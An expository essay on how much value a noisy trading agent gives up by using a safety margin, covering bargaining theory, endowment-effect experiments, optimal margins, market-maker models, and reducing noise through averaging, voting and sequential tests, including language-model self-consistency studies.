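To get the share by value, weight each gain by its size and divide by 1/6, the average gain per pair when every beneficial trade goes through:

forgone share by value = 3m² − 2m³.

| Margin | Forgone by number | Forgone by value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 43.75% | 15.6% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% |

A small margin m loses little value because it blocks few trades, each worth little. The number of blocked trades and their average gain, about m/2, both grow in proportion to m, so the lost value grows with m². Halving a small margin halves the share of trades it blocks and cuts the lost value to a quarter.

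The same holds for any spread of gains that is smooth near zero. If f is the density of beneficial gains at zero and μ is their average, a small margin m gives up a share of about f × m of the good exchanges and f × m²/(2μ) of their total value. The rule fails when gains cluster at one size. If every good exchange is worth exactly 1, raising the margin from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the share given up from none to all.

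### The same loss in bargaining

A margin of 0.25 also arises between two people who make no errors but don't know each other's values. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, the buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise, the seller keeps the item. Each side has a reason to shade its price to get a better deal. With uniform values, in one equilibrium a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12.

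A seller with a value of 0.3 then asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and the two trade at 0.47. The buyer's offer reaches the seller's price only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so the pair behaves as if it had a trading margin of 0.25. It misses 43.75% of beneficial trades and 15.6% of their value.

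Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no other set of bargaining rules does better in this setting. They showed that, with uniform values, the trades completed in any game that people would join voluntarily and that needs no outside money must have an average gain of at least 1/2. If every beneficial trade went through, the average would be only 1/3. A margin of m raises it to m + (1 − m)/3, which reaches 1/2 at m = 1/4. Making every beneficial trade happen would require an outside subsidy of at least 1/6 per pair, which equals the average gain per pair from all those trades.

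*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any two independent distributions of values, uniform or not, the best feasible mechanism keeps at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases barely more than half. Earlier work on this long-open question had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74% of the possible gains.

A fixed trading margin has no such guarantee. The best bargaining mechanism depends on how the two sides' values are distributed, whereas the margins worked out so far depend only on the noise and the number of offers. If all the good exchanges an agent meets are worth less than its margin, the agent can lose nearly all of their value. A designer therefore needs a rough estimate of the typical gain from a good exchange, as well as the noise scale.

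### Margins against typical gains

To put a price on a margin of 3τ or 11.5τ, one has to state the gains in noise scales too. Suppose the beneficial gains follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that small gains are the most common and large ones become steadily rarer. Without noise, a margin m forgoes

1 − e^(−m/μ) by number, and 1 − (1 + m/μ) e^(−m/μ) by value.

Noise blurs the cut-off. An agent accepts a gain equal to its margin half the time, a gain 3τ above the margin 95% of the time, and a gain 3τ below it 5% of the time. To find the forgone share, one multiplies the chance of refusing each gain by how common that gain is, and adds up over all gains. With logistic noise and an average gain of 5τ, the results are:

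| Margin | By number, no noise | By value, no noise | By number, with noise | By value, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| 3τ | 45% | 12% | 43% | 14% |
| 5.9τ | 69% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 11.5τ | 90% | 67% | 89% | 66% |

Even without a margin, the noisy agent refuses one good exchange in nine, but these are mostly small and make up only 2% of the total value of good exchanges. At a margin of 3τ, noise lowers the share of good exchanges refused but raises the share of value lost, because the agent accepts some of the many small gains below the margin and refuses a few of the larger gains above it. For wide margins, the formulas that ignore noise are close enough for most purposes.

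If the average gain is 5τ, raising the margin from 3τ to 11.5τ increases the share of value lost from about an eighth to two thirds. A margin of 5.9τ, which limits the average loss to an exploiter to a thousandth of the noise scale per offer, gives up about a third. These figures depend heavily on the assumed average gain. If it is 50τ instead, a margin of 11.5τ forgoes about 20% of good exchanges but only 2% of their value. An agent whose errors are small relative to its typical gain can therefore use a very wide margin and lose little value.

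The forgone share counts each offer once. If a seller leaves a good offer open and the agent judges it afresh each day, a rejection only delays the gain. With a margin of 3τ, the agent accepts a gain of τ after about eight days on average. With a margin of 11.5τ, it takes about 36,000 days, so in practice the agent refuses the offer.

### Gains that come in small steps

Suppose an agent owns ten tools and can swap each for a slightly better model, gaining 0.3m each time. Without noise, it refuses all ten swaps, although together they are worth 3m. With noise and a margin of 3τ, it accepts each swap 11% of the time, so on average it makes about one of the ten and misses nearly 90% of the value.

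If someone offers the ten new tools as one package, the gain is 3m, and the agent accepts more than 99% of the time if it judges the package with the same noise as a single tool. But it may judge each tool separately and add up the results. If the ten errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is √10, or about 3.2, times that for a single tool. The agent then accepts the package only about 85% of the time. It also accepts a package of ten tools that are only as good as its current ones about 30% of the time, compared with 5% for a single such tool. A margin that suits single items is therefore too narrow for bundles unless the agent can judge a bundle as a whole.

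Small steps do much less harm when the items replace one another. For example, a noiseless agent might hold the worst of eleven versions of a tool, each 0.3m better than the last. It refuses the second, third and fourth versions, which improve on its own by 0.3m, 0.6m and 0.9m. It accepts the fifth, which is 1.2m better, and later the ninth, which is 1.2m better again. It refuses the last two, so it gains 2.4m in total out of a possible 3m.

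A noiseless agent that receives a direct offer of the best item always finishes within m of it, because it either accepts the item or already holds something less than m worse, and later trades only improve its holding. The agent therefore loses at most m to the margin over the whole series of replacements, however many there are, whereas with separate possessions it can lose almost m on each.

This limit holds only if the agent can skip steps. Suppose Luce's coffee drinker starts with five cubes of sugar and refuses every swap he can't taste. He will still move down the row of cups once someone offers him one that is noticeably less sweet. But if he can only swap for the neighbouring cup, he keeps the five cubes. When upgrades build on one another, a margin can block the whole series in the same way, by blocking the first step.

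### The missing trades in mug markets

The best-known evidence that people refuse too many exchanges comes from classroom markets. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave every other student in a class of 44 a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the university bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. The experimenters then worked out the price at which supply met demand. They ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one round, picked at random.

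Because the 22 mugs were handed out at random, about half should have gone to people who valued them less than the typical non-owner did. Kahneman and colleagues therefore expected 11 trades in each round. Over four rounds they observed 4, 1, 2 and 2, about a fifth of the expected volume. The median owner asked for $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75, and repeating the market did not close this gap.

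The same students had just traded tokens under the same rules. The experimenter had assigned each student a fixed cash value for a token, and these values differed between students. They made 12, 11 and 10 trades, where 11 were expected each time. So the students understood the rules and had no general reluctance to trade. In separate negotiations over tokens, 21 of 26 pairs reached a deal even with only 50 cents to be gained.

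Kahneman and colleagues suggest that doubt about an item's value is necessary but not sufficient for a gap between buying and selling prices. A person who gives up a $5 bill for $6 feels no loss, because the comparison is exact. People would behave this way if they widened their margin when a comparison was noisy, but Kahneman and colleagues favour loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as the explanation.

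One of their later experiments is also evidence against a simple trading margin. Besides buyers and sellers, it included choosers, who owned no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price. With a margin like Beth's, the selling price should be as far above the choosers' value as the buying price is below it. The median seller asked for $7.12, the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, and the median buyer offered $2.87. In the terms used here, these students had a margin of about $4 for giving up a mug and 25 cents for giving up money.

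When trades go missing, a market loses less value than pairs who meet at random, because its price brings together the buyers who want the item most and the sellers who want it least. If supply and demand are straight lines, as they roughly were for the tokens, the share of value lost is the square of the share of trades lost. A market that loses 80% of its trades would then lose about 64% of the value. Over four experiments with mugs, pens and binoculars, the students made on average 31% of the expected trades, so by the same rule they lost a little under half the value.

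This counts the gap as an error, which is open to dispute. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that owning the mug changed how much people wanted it. In that case, fewer beneficial trades existed, and the students who kept their mugs missed nothing. A trading margin differs because, by definition, it makes an agent refuse trades that would be gains by its own unchanged values.

### Swaps, experience and replications

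Noise alone cannot explain why people trade too little. Suppose a random half of a group gets item A, the other half gets item B, and everyone may swap. Without a margin, the share of A-owners who swap and the share of B-owners who swap should add up to 100%, since anyone who would give up A for B would keep B if they had it. Symmetric noise doesn't change this sum, because it makes people swap by mistake as often as it makes them stay by mistake, but a margin brings it below 100%.

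In an experiment by Knetsch that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 11% of students with a mug swapped it for a Swiss chocolate bar, and 10% of those with a chocolate bar swapped it for a mug. The two rates add up to 21%. Among students who had neither and could choose, 56% took the mug, so the two items were about equally popular.

A much larger study found a weaker effect. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, added a swap to a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave each respondent either a towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about 5 euros, and offered to swap it for the other item at the end. In about 2,800 decisions, 38% of those with a towel swapped, as did 28% of those with a notebook. The overall rate was 32%, and Fehr and Kübler would have expected 50%, so about a third of the expected trades were missing, compared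 with four fifths in the first mug market.

These rates give a rough idea of how wide people's margins are. If everyone valued the two items equally and differed only through logistic noise, a swap rate of 32% would imply a margin of about 0.75τ, and the rates in Knetsch's experiment would imply about 2.1τ. Both are probably underestimates because people's tastes also differ. That spreads out the apparent gains, so it takes a wider margin to keep the swap rate this low.

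Experience seems to reduce the reluctance. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, tested nearly 500 people active in a real marketplace. Inexperienced consumers behaved much like the mug owners, while those with a lot of market experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts. Most of the change came from experienced traders becoming more willing to part with what they had. This agrees with the choosers' prices, which also put the gap on the selling side.

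It is less clear what the experienced traders had learned. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) separate uncertainty about the items (choice uncertainty) from uncertainty about the act of trading (trade uncertainty), and conjecture that trade uncertainty matters more. If they are right, much of the missing trade has little to do with choice noise. For example, a person who fears being cheated may refuse a swap even when sure which item is better.

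Recent large studies have found little support for loss aversion as an explanation. Fehr and Kübler measured it with hypothetical gambles and found no relationship with swapping. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, confirmed the gap between buying and selling prices for lotteries among 4,000 US adults, but found that the gap also had little to do with loss aversion. The gap appears well established, but its cause seems uncertain, so it is hard to say how much of the missing trade was a real loss.

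### Choosing the longer line

An experiment with an objectively right answer avoids this problem. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) asked 113 people to choose the longer of two lines on a screen, which they could view only one at a time. The longer line was always 240 pixels and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. People knew that the lines were never equal. Choosing a longer line earned more money, at 33 cents per pixel, if the computer drew that trial for payment. In half of the trials, people had to pick a line. In the other half, they could also say they were indifferent, and the computer then flipped a coin for them.

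Each person judged each of the 12 pairs five times with the extra option and five times without it, which gives 565 choices per pair in each condition. These are the counts for four of the pairs:

| Difference | Wrong choices, without → with option | Right choices, without → with option | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 284 → 201 | 281 → 259 | 105 |
| 5 pixels | 174 → 141 | 391 → 340 | 84 |
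| 15 pixels | 51 → 34 | 514 → 480 | 51 |
| 30 pixels | 8 → 6 | 557 → 547 | 12 |

If "indifferent" had meant keeping the line one already held, each wrong choice would have been a false trade and each right choice a good exchange. At a difference of 1 pixel, the option removed 83 wrong choices and 22 right ones. At 5 pixels, it removed 33 wrong choices and 51 right ones. As the difference grows, a careful answer therefore gives up more good exchanges and prevents fewer false trades.

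Over all 12 pairs, wrong choices fell by 24% and right choices by 9%. When each choice is weighted by the number of pixels at stake, the loss of right choices is 6%. The gap between 9% and 6% is smaller than the formulas for a margin would suggest, because people sometimes said they were indifferent even when the difference was large.

People were also inconsistent about when they were indifferent. In 518 cases, someone said they were indifferent at least once in five looks at the same pair, but they said so all five times in only three of those cases. Duffy and Smith point out that standard random utility models don't allow for indifference. A margin applied to a noisy comparison allows for it and also accounts for the inconsistency, because the same small difference will sometimes appear to exceed the margin and sometimes not.

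Such a margin fits the counts fairly well. Logistic noise with a scale of about 6.4 pixels reproduces most of the choices people made when they had to pick a line. With an added margin of 2.4 pixels, chosen to match the number of indifferent answers at 1 pixel, the model predicts 339 right and 135 wrong choices at 5 pixels. Duffy and Smith counted 340 and 141. At 30 pixels it predicts about 4 indifferent answers, but there were 12. The extra ones may come from people who weren't paying attention, which would be a kind of tremble.

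The fitted margin is about 0.4τ, an eighth of the 3τ margin. People in this experiment had little reason to use a wider margin. There was no dealer to exploit their errors, and mistaking the shorter line for the longer one when the lines differed by 1 pixel cost them at most 33 cents.

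## Which margin is best, and when is it zero?

An agent gains by widening its margin as long as the exchanges whose apparent gain only just reaches the margin lose value on average. At the best margin, these exchanges break even. To find that margin, the agent has to know how much an apparent gain of a given size is actually worth on average, which depends on the offers it receives as well as on its noise.

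### Deriving the best margin

Suppose the true gain g from an offer follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation w. The agent sees an apparent gain x = g + ε, where ε is an independent normal error with standard deviation s. Switching may also cost the agent an amount c, such as the value of its time, which g doesn't include.

A large apparent gain is usually part real gain and part lucky error. The best estimate of the true gain therefore lies between the apparent gain and the average offer:

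E(g | x) = μ + (x − μ) × w²/(w² + s²).

For example, suppose offers average −2 with a spread w of 4, and the noise s is 3. The fraction is then 16/25, or 0.64. An offer that appears to gain 3 is 5 above the average, so its expected true gain is −2 + 0.64 × 5, or 1.2.

The agent should accept when this estimate exceeds c. Solving for x gives

x > c(1 + s²/w²) − μs²/w².

The right-hand side is the best margin. In the example, it is 2 × 9/16, or about 1.1, if switching is free, and 1.9 if switching costs 0.5. The margin rises by more than the cost because the agent needs an extra apparent gain of about 0.8 to expect an extra true gain of 0.5.

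With free switching, doubling the noise quadruples the best margin, from 1.1 to 4.5. This table gives the agent's average true gain per offer, counting each refusal as zero:

| Margin | Noise of 3 | Noise of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

When the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the best margin earns only 6% more than no margin, and any margin up to about 2.3 does at least as well as none. With a margin of 9, or three standard deviations, this agent gives up more than four fifths of what it could earn. When the standard deviation is 6, the best margin triples the agent's gain compared with no margin.

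An agent can estimate all three quantities from its own records. It can estimate s by judging the same pair repeatedly. The apparent gains of all its offers have mean μ and variance w² + s². If they average −2 with a standard deviation of 5, and s is 3, then μ is −2 and w is √(25 − 9), or 4. The records must include refused offers, because the accepted ones are biased towards offers that looked good.

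### When offers are as often good as bad

The best margin is zero, however large the noise, if the average offer is neither good nor bad (μ = 0) and switching is free (c = 0). An offer that looks slightly good is then a little more likely to be a gain than a loss, so refusing it lowers the average gain. For example, with a spread of 4 and noise of 6, an agent without a margin gains 0.89 per offer on average, even though 31% of the exchanges it accepts are false trades. A margin of 4.5 would reduce the average gain to 0.73.

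This also holds without normal distributions, as long as gains and losses of each size are equally common and errors are symmetric, with small errors more likely than large ones. An apparent gain is then at least as likely to come from a true gain of any given size as from a loss of the same size. Logistic noise meets the condition on errors.

As the agent trades, bad offers tend to become more common than good ones. Suppose items vary in value with a standard deviation of 4, and the agent knows it holds one worth 4 more than average. A randomly chosen item is then worth 4 less than its own on average, so μ is −4, and with noise of 3 the best margin is 2.25. An agent that started with an average item and no margin should therefore raise its margin as its holding improves.

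If the average offer is good, the formula gives a negative margin, so the agent should accept some offers that look slightly bad. This may be sensible with a friend who only suggests improvements, but it is dangerous with strangers, because an exploiter can take far more from an agent that accepts apparent losses.

### Can a threshold improve noisy choices?

Horan, Manzini and Mariotti (2018), in *Precision May Harm*, study a related question for a wider range of errors. Their agent perceives the values of two options with noise. If the perceived values differ by more than a threshold σ, it chooses the option that seems better. Otherwise it flips a coin. They ask whether a larger σ, which makes the agent's judgement coarser, can make it more likely to choose the better option.

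In their example, a referee compares two papers for a journal. Paper A has a true quality of 5, but the referee sees it as a 2 one time in ten. Paper B has a quality of 3, which the referee always sees correctly. This referee ranks B above A 10% of the time. A second referee makes the same errors but cannot distinguish qualities only one point apart. When A looks like a 2, this referee calls the papers equal. An editor who flips a coin in those cases picks the worse paper only 5% of the time overall.

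Coarser judgement helps here because the referee's wrong verdicts are all narrow and the right ones are all clear. Horan and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let f be the probability density of the perceived difference, counted as positive when the better option looks better. Widening the threshold slightly from σ changes the chance of a correct choice at the rate

½ [f(−σ) − f(σ)].

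A wider threshold therefore helps only if the agent is more likely to perceive a difference of σ in the wrong direction than in the right one. The probability densities of these two perceptions are equal at σ = 0, so a very small threshold changes the agent's accuracy by much less than the size of the threshold.

Under logistic noise, any threshold above zero makes the agent less likely to choose the better option. If one option is better by one noise scale, τ, the agent chooses it 73.1% of the time with no threshold. A threshold of 0.1τ lowers this by only about 0.05 percentage points. A threshold of τ lowers it to 69%, and one of 3τ lowers it to 55%, which is not much better than flipping a coin every time.

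Horan and colleagues prove that coarser judgement never helps when the errors on the two options are independent and single-peaked, and either have the same distribution or are both symmetric. These conditions cover the standard logit and normal models. Coarser judgement can help when the difference between the errors is skewed, which may happen when an agent is more familiar with one option or tends to overrate things more than it underrates them. In one example, both options have Gumbel errors, but those on the first are twice as large. The first option is better on average because its errors have a long upper tail, but the second looks better more than half the time. Widening the threshold to about 4.2 raises the chance of choosing the first option, and widening it further lowers that chance.

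The published version, *When is coarseness not a curse* (2022), keeps the main conclusion that finer perception always helps when values are noise-free but can do harm when they are noisy.

A trading agent keeps what it has instead of flipping a coin, so a wider margin always helps if the held item is better and always hurts if the offered item is better. Even a tiny margin has a first-order effect in each case. When the items' values differ by one noise scale (τ), a margin of 0.1τ lowers the chance of accepting the offered item by 2.0 percentage points if it is better and by 1.9 points if it is worse.

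If the held item is better as often as the offered one, these effects nearly cancel. The trading agent is then right exactly as often as an agent that flips a coin, so the results of Horan and colleagues apply to it unchanged. By ignoring one-point differences, an editor who holds paper A avoids a 10% chance of error, but an editor who holds B still has a 10% chance of missing A. The average chance of error is 5%, as with the coin. A margin can therefore help even with balanced offers, but only if the agent's errors are lopsided in the right way.

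All of this treats the noise as error. But noise can also reflect real changes in taste, as with Monroe's Amy, who valued a lottery ticket differently from one occasion to the next. Horan and colleagues show that when it does, a wider threshold never raises the agent's expected utility, whatever the distribution. Such an agent should have no margin if it cares only about its taste at the time.

### Choosing the best-looking of several offers

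An agent that picks the most attractive of several offers tends to pick one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the agent estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the agent overestimates the option it picks by 0.85 on average.

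Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the agent then picks the best option more often. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.21 and the agent is right 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after finding an error in their simulation, having first reported a disappointment of 0.22 at one standard deviation.

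The curse can make a margin fail even if it works well for single offers. Suppose the agent knows the value of its own item and misjudges only the offered ones. With a margin of two standard deviations, it accepts a single item of equal value about 2% of the time. If a dealer shows it 30 of these items at once, about half the time at least one appears to clear the margin.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand, as in the derivation above, and compare the adjusted estimates, so the agent doesn't need a separate margin for each number of offers. When the offers vary little compared with the noise, the formula already gives a wide margin if switching costs anything. With s = 1, a spread of 0.2 and a switching cost of 0.1, the best margin is 0.1 × 26, or 2.6. If switching is free and offers are balanced, the agent should still take the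 best-looking offer, provided it looks better than the held item. The agent will probably gain less than it hoped, but it will gain on average.

*Perceiving Prospects Properly* (Steiner and Stewart, 2016) makes a similar argument about noisy perception. If each perceived value is unbiased, the chosen option is overvalued on average, and the best way of perceiving has to correct for this. The abstract of an earlier version listed a bias towards the status quo, which acts much like a trading margin, among the features of the best correction. The abstract of the published article mentions only the overweighting of unlikely events, so this is weak support for a margin.

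### Offers from someone who profits from mistakes

The other party to an exchange also selects offers. Suppose a dealer can choose from a balanced set of offers with a spread of 4, and gains whatever the agent loses. He makes only the offers on which the agent loses, and these lose 3.2 on average. No margin is wide enough against this dealer, since even his most attractive offer is a loss. (Entering −3.2 into the formula would give a finite margin, because the normal distribution wrongly assumes that a few of his offers are good.)

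Most sellers are less dangerous, because they can profit from an exchange that also benefits the buyer. Someone with two umbrellas and no coat may gladly swap with someone who has two coats. But an agent often can't tell which kind of trader it is facing.

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out the consequences for a market maker, a dealer who offers to buy or sell a share at posted prices. Their market maker has no trading costs and no choice noise, and competition keeps his expected profit at zero. In one of their examples, a share will turn out to be worth 1 or 11. If both are equally likely, it is worth 6 on average. Some customers are insiders who know the true value, and the rest buy or sell with equal probability for reasons of their own.

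If a fraction a of the customers are insiders, the market maker breaks even by selling at 6 + 5a and buying at 6 − 5a. With 20% insiders, he sells at 7 and buys at 5. Out of 100 customers, each arriving in a fresh situation like this, he sells on average to 10 insiders and 40 others. He loses 40 in total to the insiders, who pay 7 for a share worth 11, and gains 40 from the others, who pay 7 for a share worth 6 on average.

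His margin of 1 on each side comes from the information in the customer's decision. When a customer buys, the chance that the share is worth 11 rises from 50% to 60%, and its expected value rises to 7. The market maker thus sets his price to allow for what he will learn if someone accepts it. An agent that receives an offer can reason in the same way, since the other party's willingness to trade is evidence about the item.

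Glosten and Milgrom show that the gap between the two prices widens when insiders become more numerous or better informed, and when the other customers become more sensitive to price. If insiders are too numerous or too well informed, there may be no price at which the market maker can break even, and trade stops. It resumes only after the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way, because the trades that would have revealed it have stopped.

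A noisy agent's best margin also depends on what share of its offers come from an exploiter. Suppose the agent has noise of 3. Ordinary traders make it balanced offers with a spread of 4, and an exploiter makes offers that always lose the agent 2, which is close to the exploiter's best fee against this agent if it has no margin. At each apparent gain, the agent can weigh the expected gain from an ordinary offer against the loss of 2 from an exploiter's, each multiplied by its probability. If switching is free, the best margin is 0.4 when one offer in ten comes from the exploiter, 2.2 when half do, and 5.0 when nine in ten do.

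### One margin or several

When half the offers come from the exploiter, this agent gains 0.39 per offer with no margin and 0.50 with the best single margin. If it could recognise the exploiter, it would gain 0.64 per offer by refusing all his offers and using no margin with everyone else.

Glosten and Milgrom's market maker has to charge everyone the same because his customers are anonymous. But a dealer can sometimes learn from the size of a trade. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets*, add size to this kind of model, where it affects the price because it changes what people think the asset is worth. A trading agent could likewise demand a larger margin on unusually large or urgent offers, if exploiters tend to make them.

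An exploiter can get around a margin that depends on the source of an offer by posing as an ordinary trader. In the example, distinguishing between sources beats the best single margin only if no more than about 55% of the exploiter's offers pass as ordinary. That leaves a fair amount of room for error, but a patient exploiter has a good reason to keep improving his disguise, and each offer that passes as ordinary faces no margin.

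Setting a fixed margin takes much less information than calculating the best one, because the fixed margin's limit on the average loss per offer holds against any opponent. The best-margin formula requires μ and w as well as the noise, and past offers are a poor guide to μ and w if a new trader can change them suddenly.

A fixed preference for one's own goods can make up for poor reasoning about other traders. In *The Endowment Effect as blessing*, Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2013) model barter between people who fail to allow for what their partners know and so tend to accept too many bad goods. In the long run, people in the model also overvalue what they own by just enough to cancel the mistake. In a later version, Frenkel and colleagues find that the two biases can persist for a long time even if they only partly offset each other.

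The best policy is probably a fixed margin for unknown sources and a lower one for sources that the agent can identify and that have nothing to gain from its mistakes. A good record alone is a weaker reason to lower the margin, since a dealer can make 50 fair offers to earn a low margin and then exploit it on the fifty-first.

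## Can the agent reduce its noise instead of widening its margin?

Every protective margin worked out so far is a multiple of the noise, so an agent that halves its noise can halve its margin. It can reduce the noise by judging each offer several times, and it can make fewer fresh errors by remembering earlier judgements.

### Averaging several valuations

If an agent judges an offer n times with independent errors and averages the apparent gains, the standard deviation of the noise falls from s to s/√n. With normal noise and one judgement per offer, the agent needs a margin of 4.3s to keep the chance of any false trade in 1,000 offers at 1%. Averaging sixteen judgements per offer cuts the noise to s/4 and the required margin to about 1.1s.

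Suppose the gains from good exchanges follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5s. An agent that judges each exchange once and uses a margin of 4.3s refuses 57% of good exchanges and loses 21% of their value. If it judges each exchange 16 times and uses a margin of 1.1s, it refuses 19% of good exchanges and loses 2% of their value.

This takes 16,000 judgements instead of 1,000. Halving the margin again would take 64 judgements per offer and could recover at most the last 2%. If each judgement costs 0.01s and half of all offers are good, the sum of lost value and computing cost is lowest at about eight judgements per offer.

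Averaging helps even more with logistic noise, because an average is far off only if several errors are large. Averaging 16 judgements cuts the margin for 1,000 offers from 11.5τ to about 2.0τ, a factor of nearly six instead of four. Averaging doesn't help with Cauchy noise, because the average of 16 Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error.

An agent that averages its judgements still needs some margin. If the noise is normally distributed, an exploiter can take up to 0.17s per offer from an agent with no margin, and averaging 16 judgements only lowers this to 0.04s. Combining that averaging with the margin of 1.1s lowers it to less than a millionth of s.

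### Voting on each offer

An agent can also decide several times whether to accept, and follow the majority. If it accepts with probability p each time, a majority of three accepts with probability 3p² − 2p³. With logistic noise, this gives:

| True gain | One decision, margin 3τ | Majority of three, margin 3τ | One decision, margin 5τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.65% | 0.67% |
| 1τ | 12% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
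| 3τ | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 5τ | 88% | 96% | 50% |
| 7τ | 98% | 99.9% | 88% |

The majority of three accepts an equal item about as rarely as a single decision with a margin of 5τ, but it accepts far more of the exchanges worth 3τ or more. It also doesn't always need all three votes. The agent can stop if the first two agree, so an equal item takes 2.1 votes on average. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) describes stopping a vote once the remaining votes cannot change the result, and applies this to language models.

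Voting makes the agent's cutoff sharper but doesn't move it. However many votes the agent takes, it accepts a gain equal to its margin half the time, so an agent with no margin still accepts half of all equal-value swaps. A small fee barely helps. At a fee of 0.1τ, the agent accepts an otherwise equal item 47.5% of the time with a single decision and 31% of the time with a majority of 101 votes.

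Requiring unanimity does move the cutoff. With no margin and ten votes, the agent accepts one equal item in 1,024 and accepts a gain of 2.6τ half the time. An agent that decides only once would need a margin of 6.9τ to refuse equal items as reliably.

Voting also protects against trembles, which a margin cannot do. If an agent accepts 1% of offers by accident, a majority of three votes will accept by accident only 0.03% of the time, provided the trembles are independent. Extreme errors also matter less, because a wild overestimate counts as only one vote. With Cauchy noise, using a majority of 17 votes cuts the margin needed for 1,000 offers from about 32,000 noise scales to about 3.1.

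A language model needs more votes when the options are closer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair. Eleven votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time overall, but even 50 votes were too few for the less consistent half of the pairs. When the models scored the answers separately, the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of ten on average, while the noise in a single score was about 0.6 points. When options are this close, a trading agent would lose little by keeping what it has, and doing so takes less computation than 50 votes.

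### Stopping when the answer is clear

An agent that always makes a fixed number of judgements wastes effort on obvious cases. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, the agent stops once the evidence is strong enough. It first picks two hypotheses, for example that a swap gains nothing or that it gains s. It then chooses the error rates it will tolerate, α for accepting a worthless swap and β for refusing one worth s. After each judgement, it divides the probability of the results so far if the swap gains s by their probability if it gains nothing. It accepts the swap when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, refuses when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise judges again.

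With α = 5% and β = 10%, the thresholds are 18 and about 0.105. If the noise is normal with s = 1, an apparent gain of x multiplies the ratio by e^(x − 0.5). If the agent sees apparent gains of 1.6, 0.3, 2.1 and 1.7, the ratio goes to 3.0, 2.5, 12 and 40. The agent accepts after the fourth judgement, when the ratio first exceeds 18.

To keep the chance of any false trade over 1,000 offers to 1%, α must be 0.00001. With β still at 10%, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 5 judgements for a worthless swap and 20 for one worth s. A test with a fixed number of judgements would need 31 for every offer. When the swap is either worthless or worth s, no test with the same two error rates needs fewer judgements on average than Wald's sequential test.

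If the agent records only yes or no, it can stop as soon as one answer leads by k votes. This is Wald's test for two hypotheses that lie equally far on either side of an even split. Under logistic noise, the odds of a yes are e^((g − m)/τ). The chance that yes gets k votes ahead first is the standard gambler's ruin result, which here becomes

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(g − m)/τ)).

This is the formula for a single decision with a noise scale of τ/k. Waiting for a three-vote lead therefore cuts the noise to a third and reduces the margin for 1,000 offers from 11.5τ to 3.8τ. The agent needs nine votes on average when the true gain equals the margin, and fewer otherwise. With a margin of 3τ, it accepts an item of equal value about once in 8,100 times and takes 3.3 votes on average to decide.

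*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wald's test to language models, which often answer a question many times and return the most common answer. The test compares the two leading answers. Its settings are unusual. Each vote for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0002, and the upper threshold is about 1.0005, so sampling stops when one answer leads by three votes.

With OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort, this rule used 85% fewer tokens on 30 math contest problems than always taking 40 samples, and accuracy stayed at 90%. At low effort, it used 64% fewer tokens and accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of three problems. On two larger tests, it used 86% and 89% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.5 and 0.7 points. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also used the model's confidence in each answer, and cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7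 while keeping accuracy within 0.4 points.

When two answers are nearly tied, the agent still needs many samples to tell them apart. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities, so halving the gap quadruples it. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading the model's probabilities for all the answers, instead of one sampled answer, can make the growth roughly linear in the inverse of the gap. Huang, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the gap on 90 multiple-choice questions and measured how many samples a small model needed for 95% confidence. At a gap of 0.61, it needed 25 samples with the probabilities and 42 without them. At a gap of 0.10, it needed 77 with them and about 1,590 without. Accuracy was 71% to 73% throughout.

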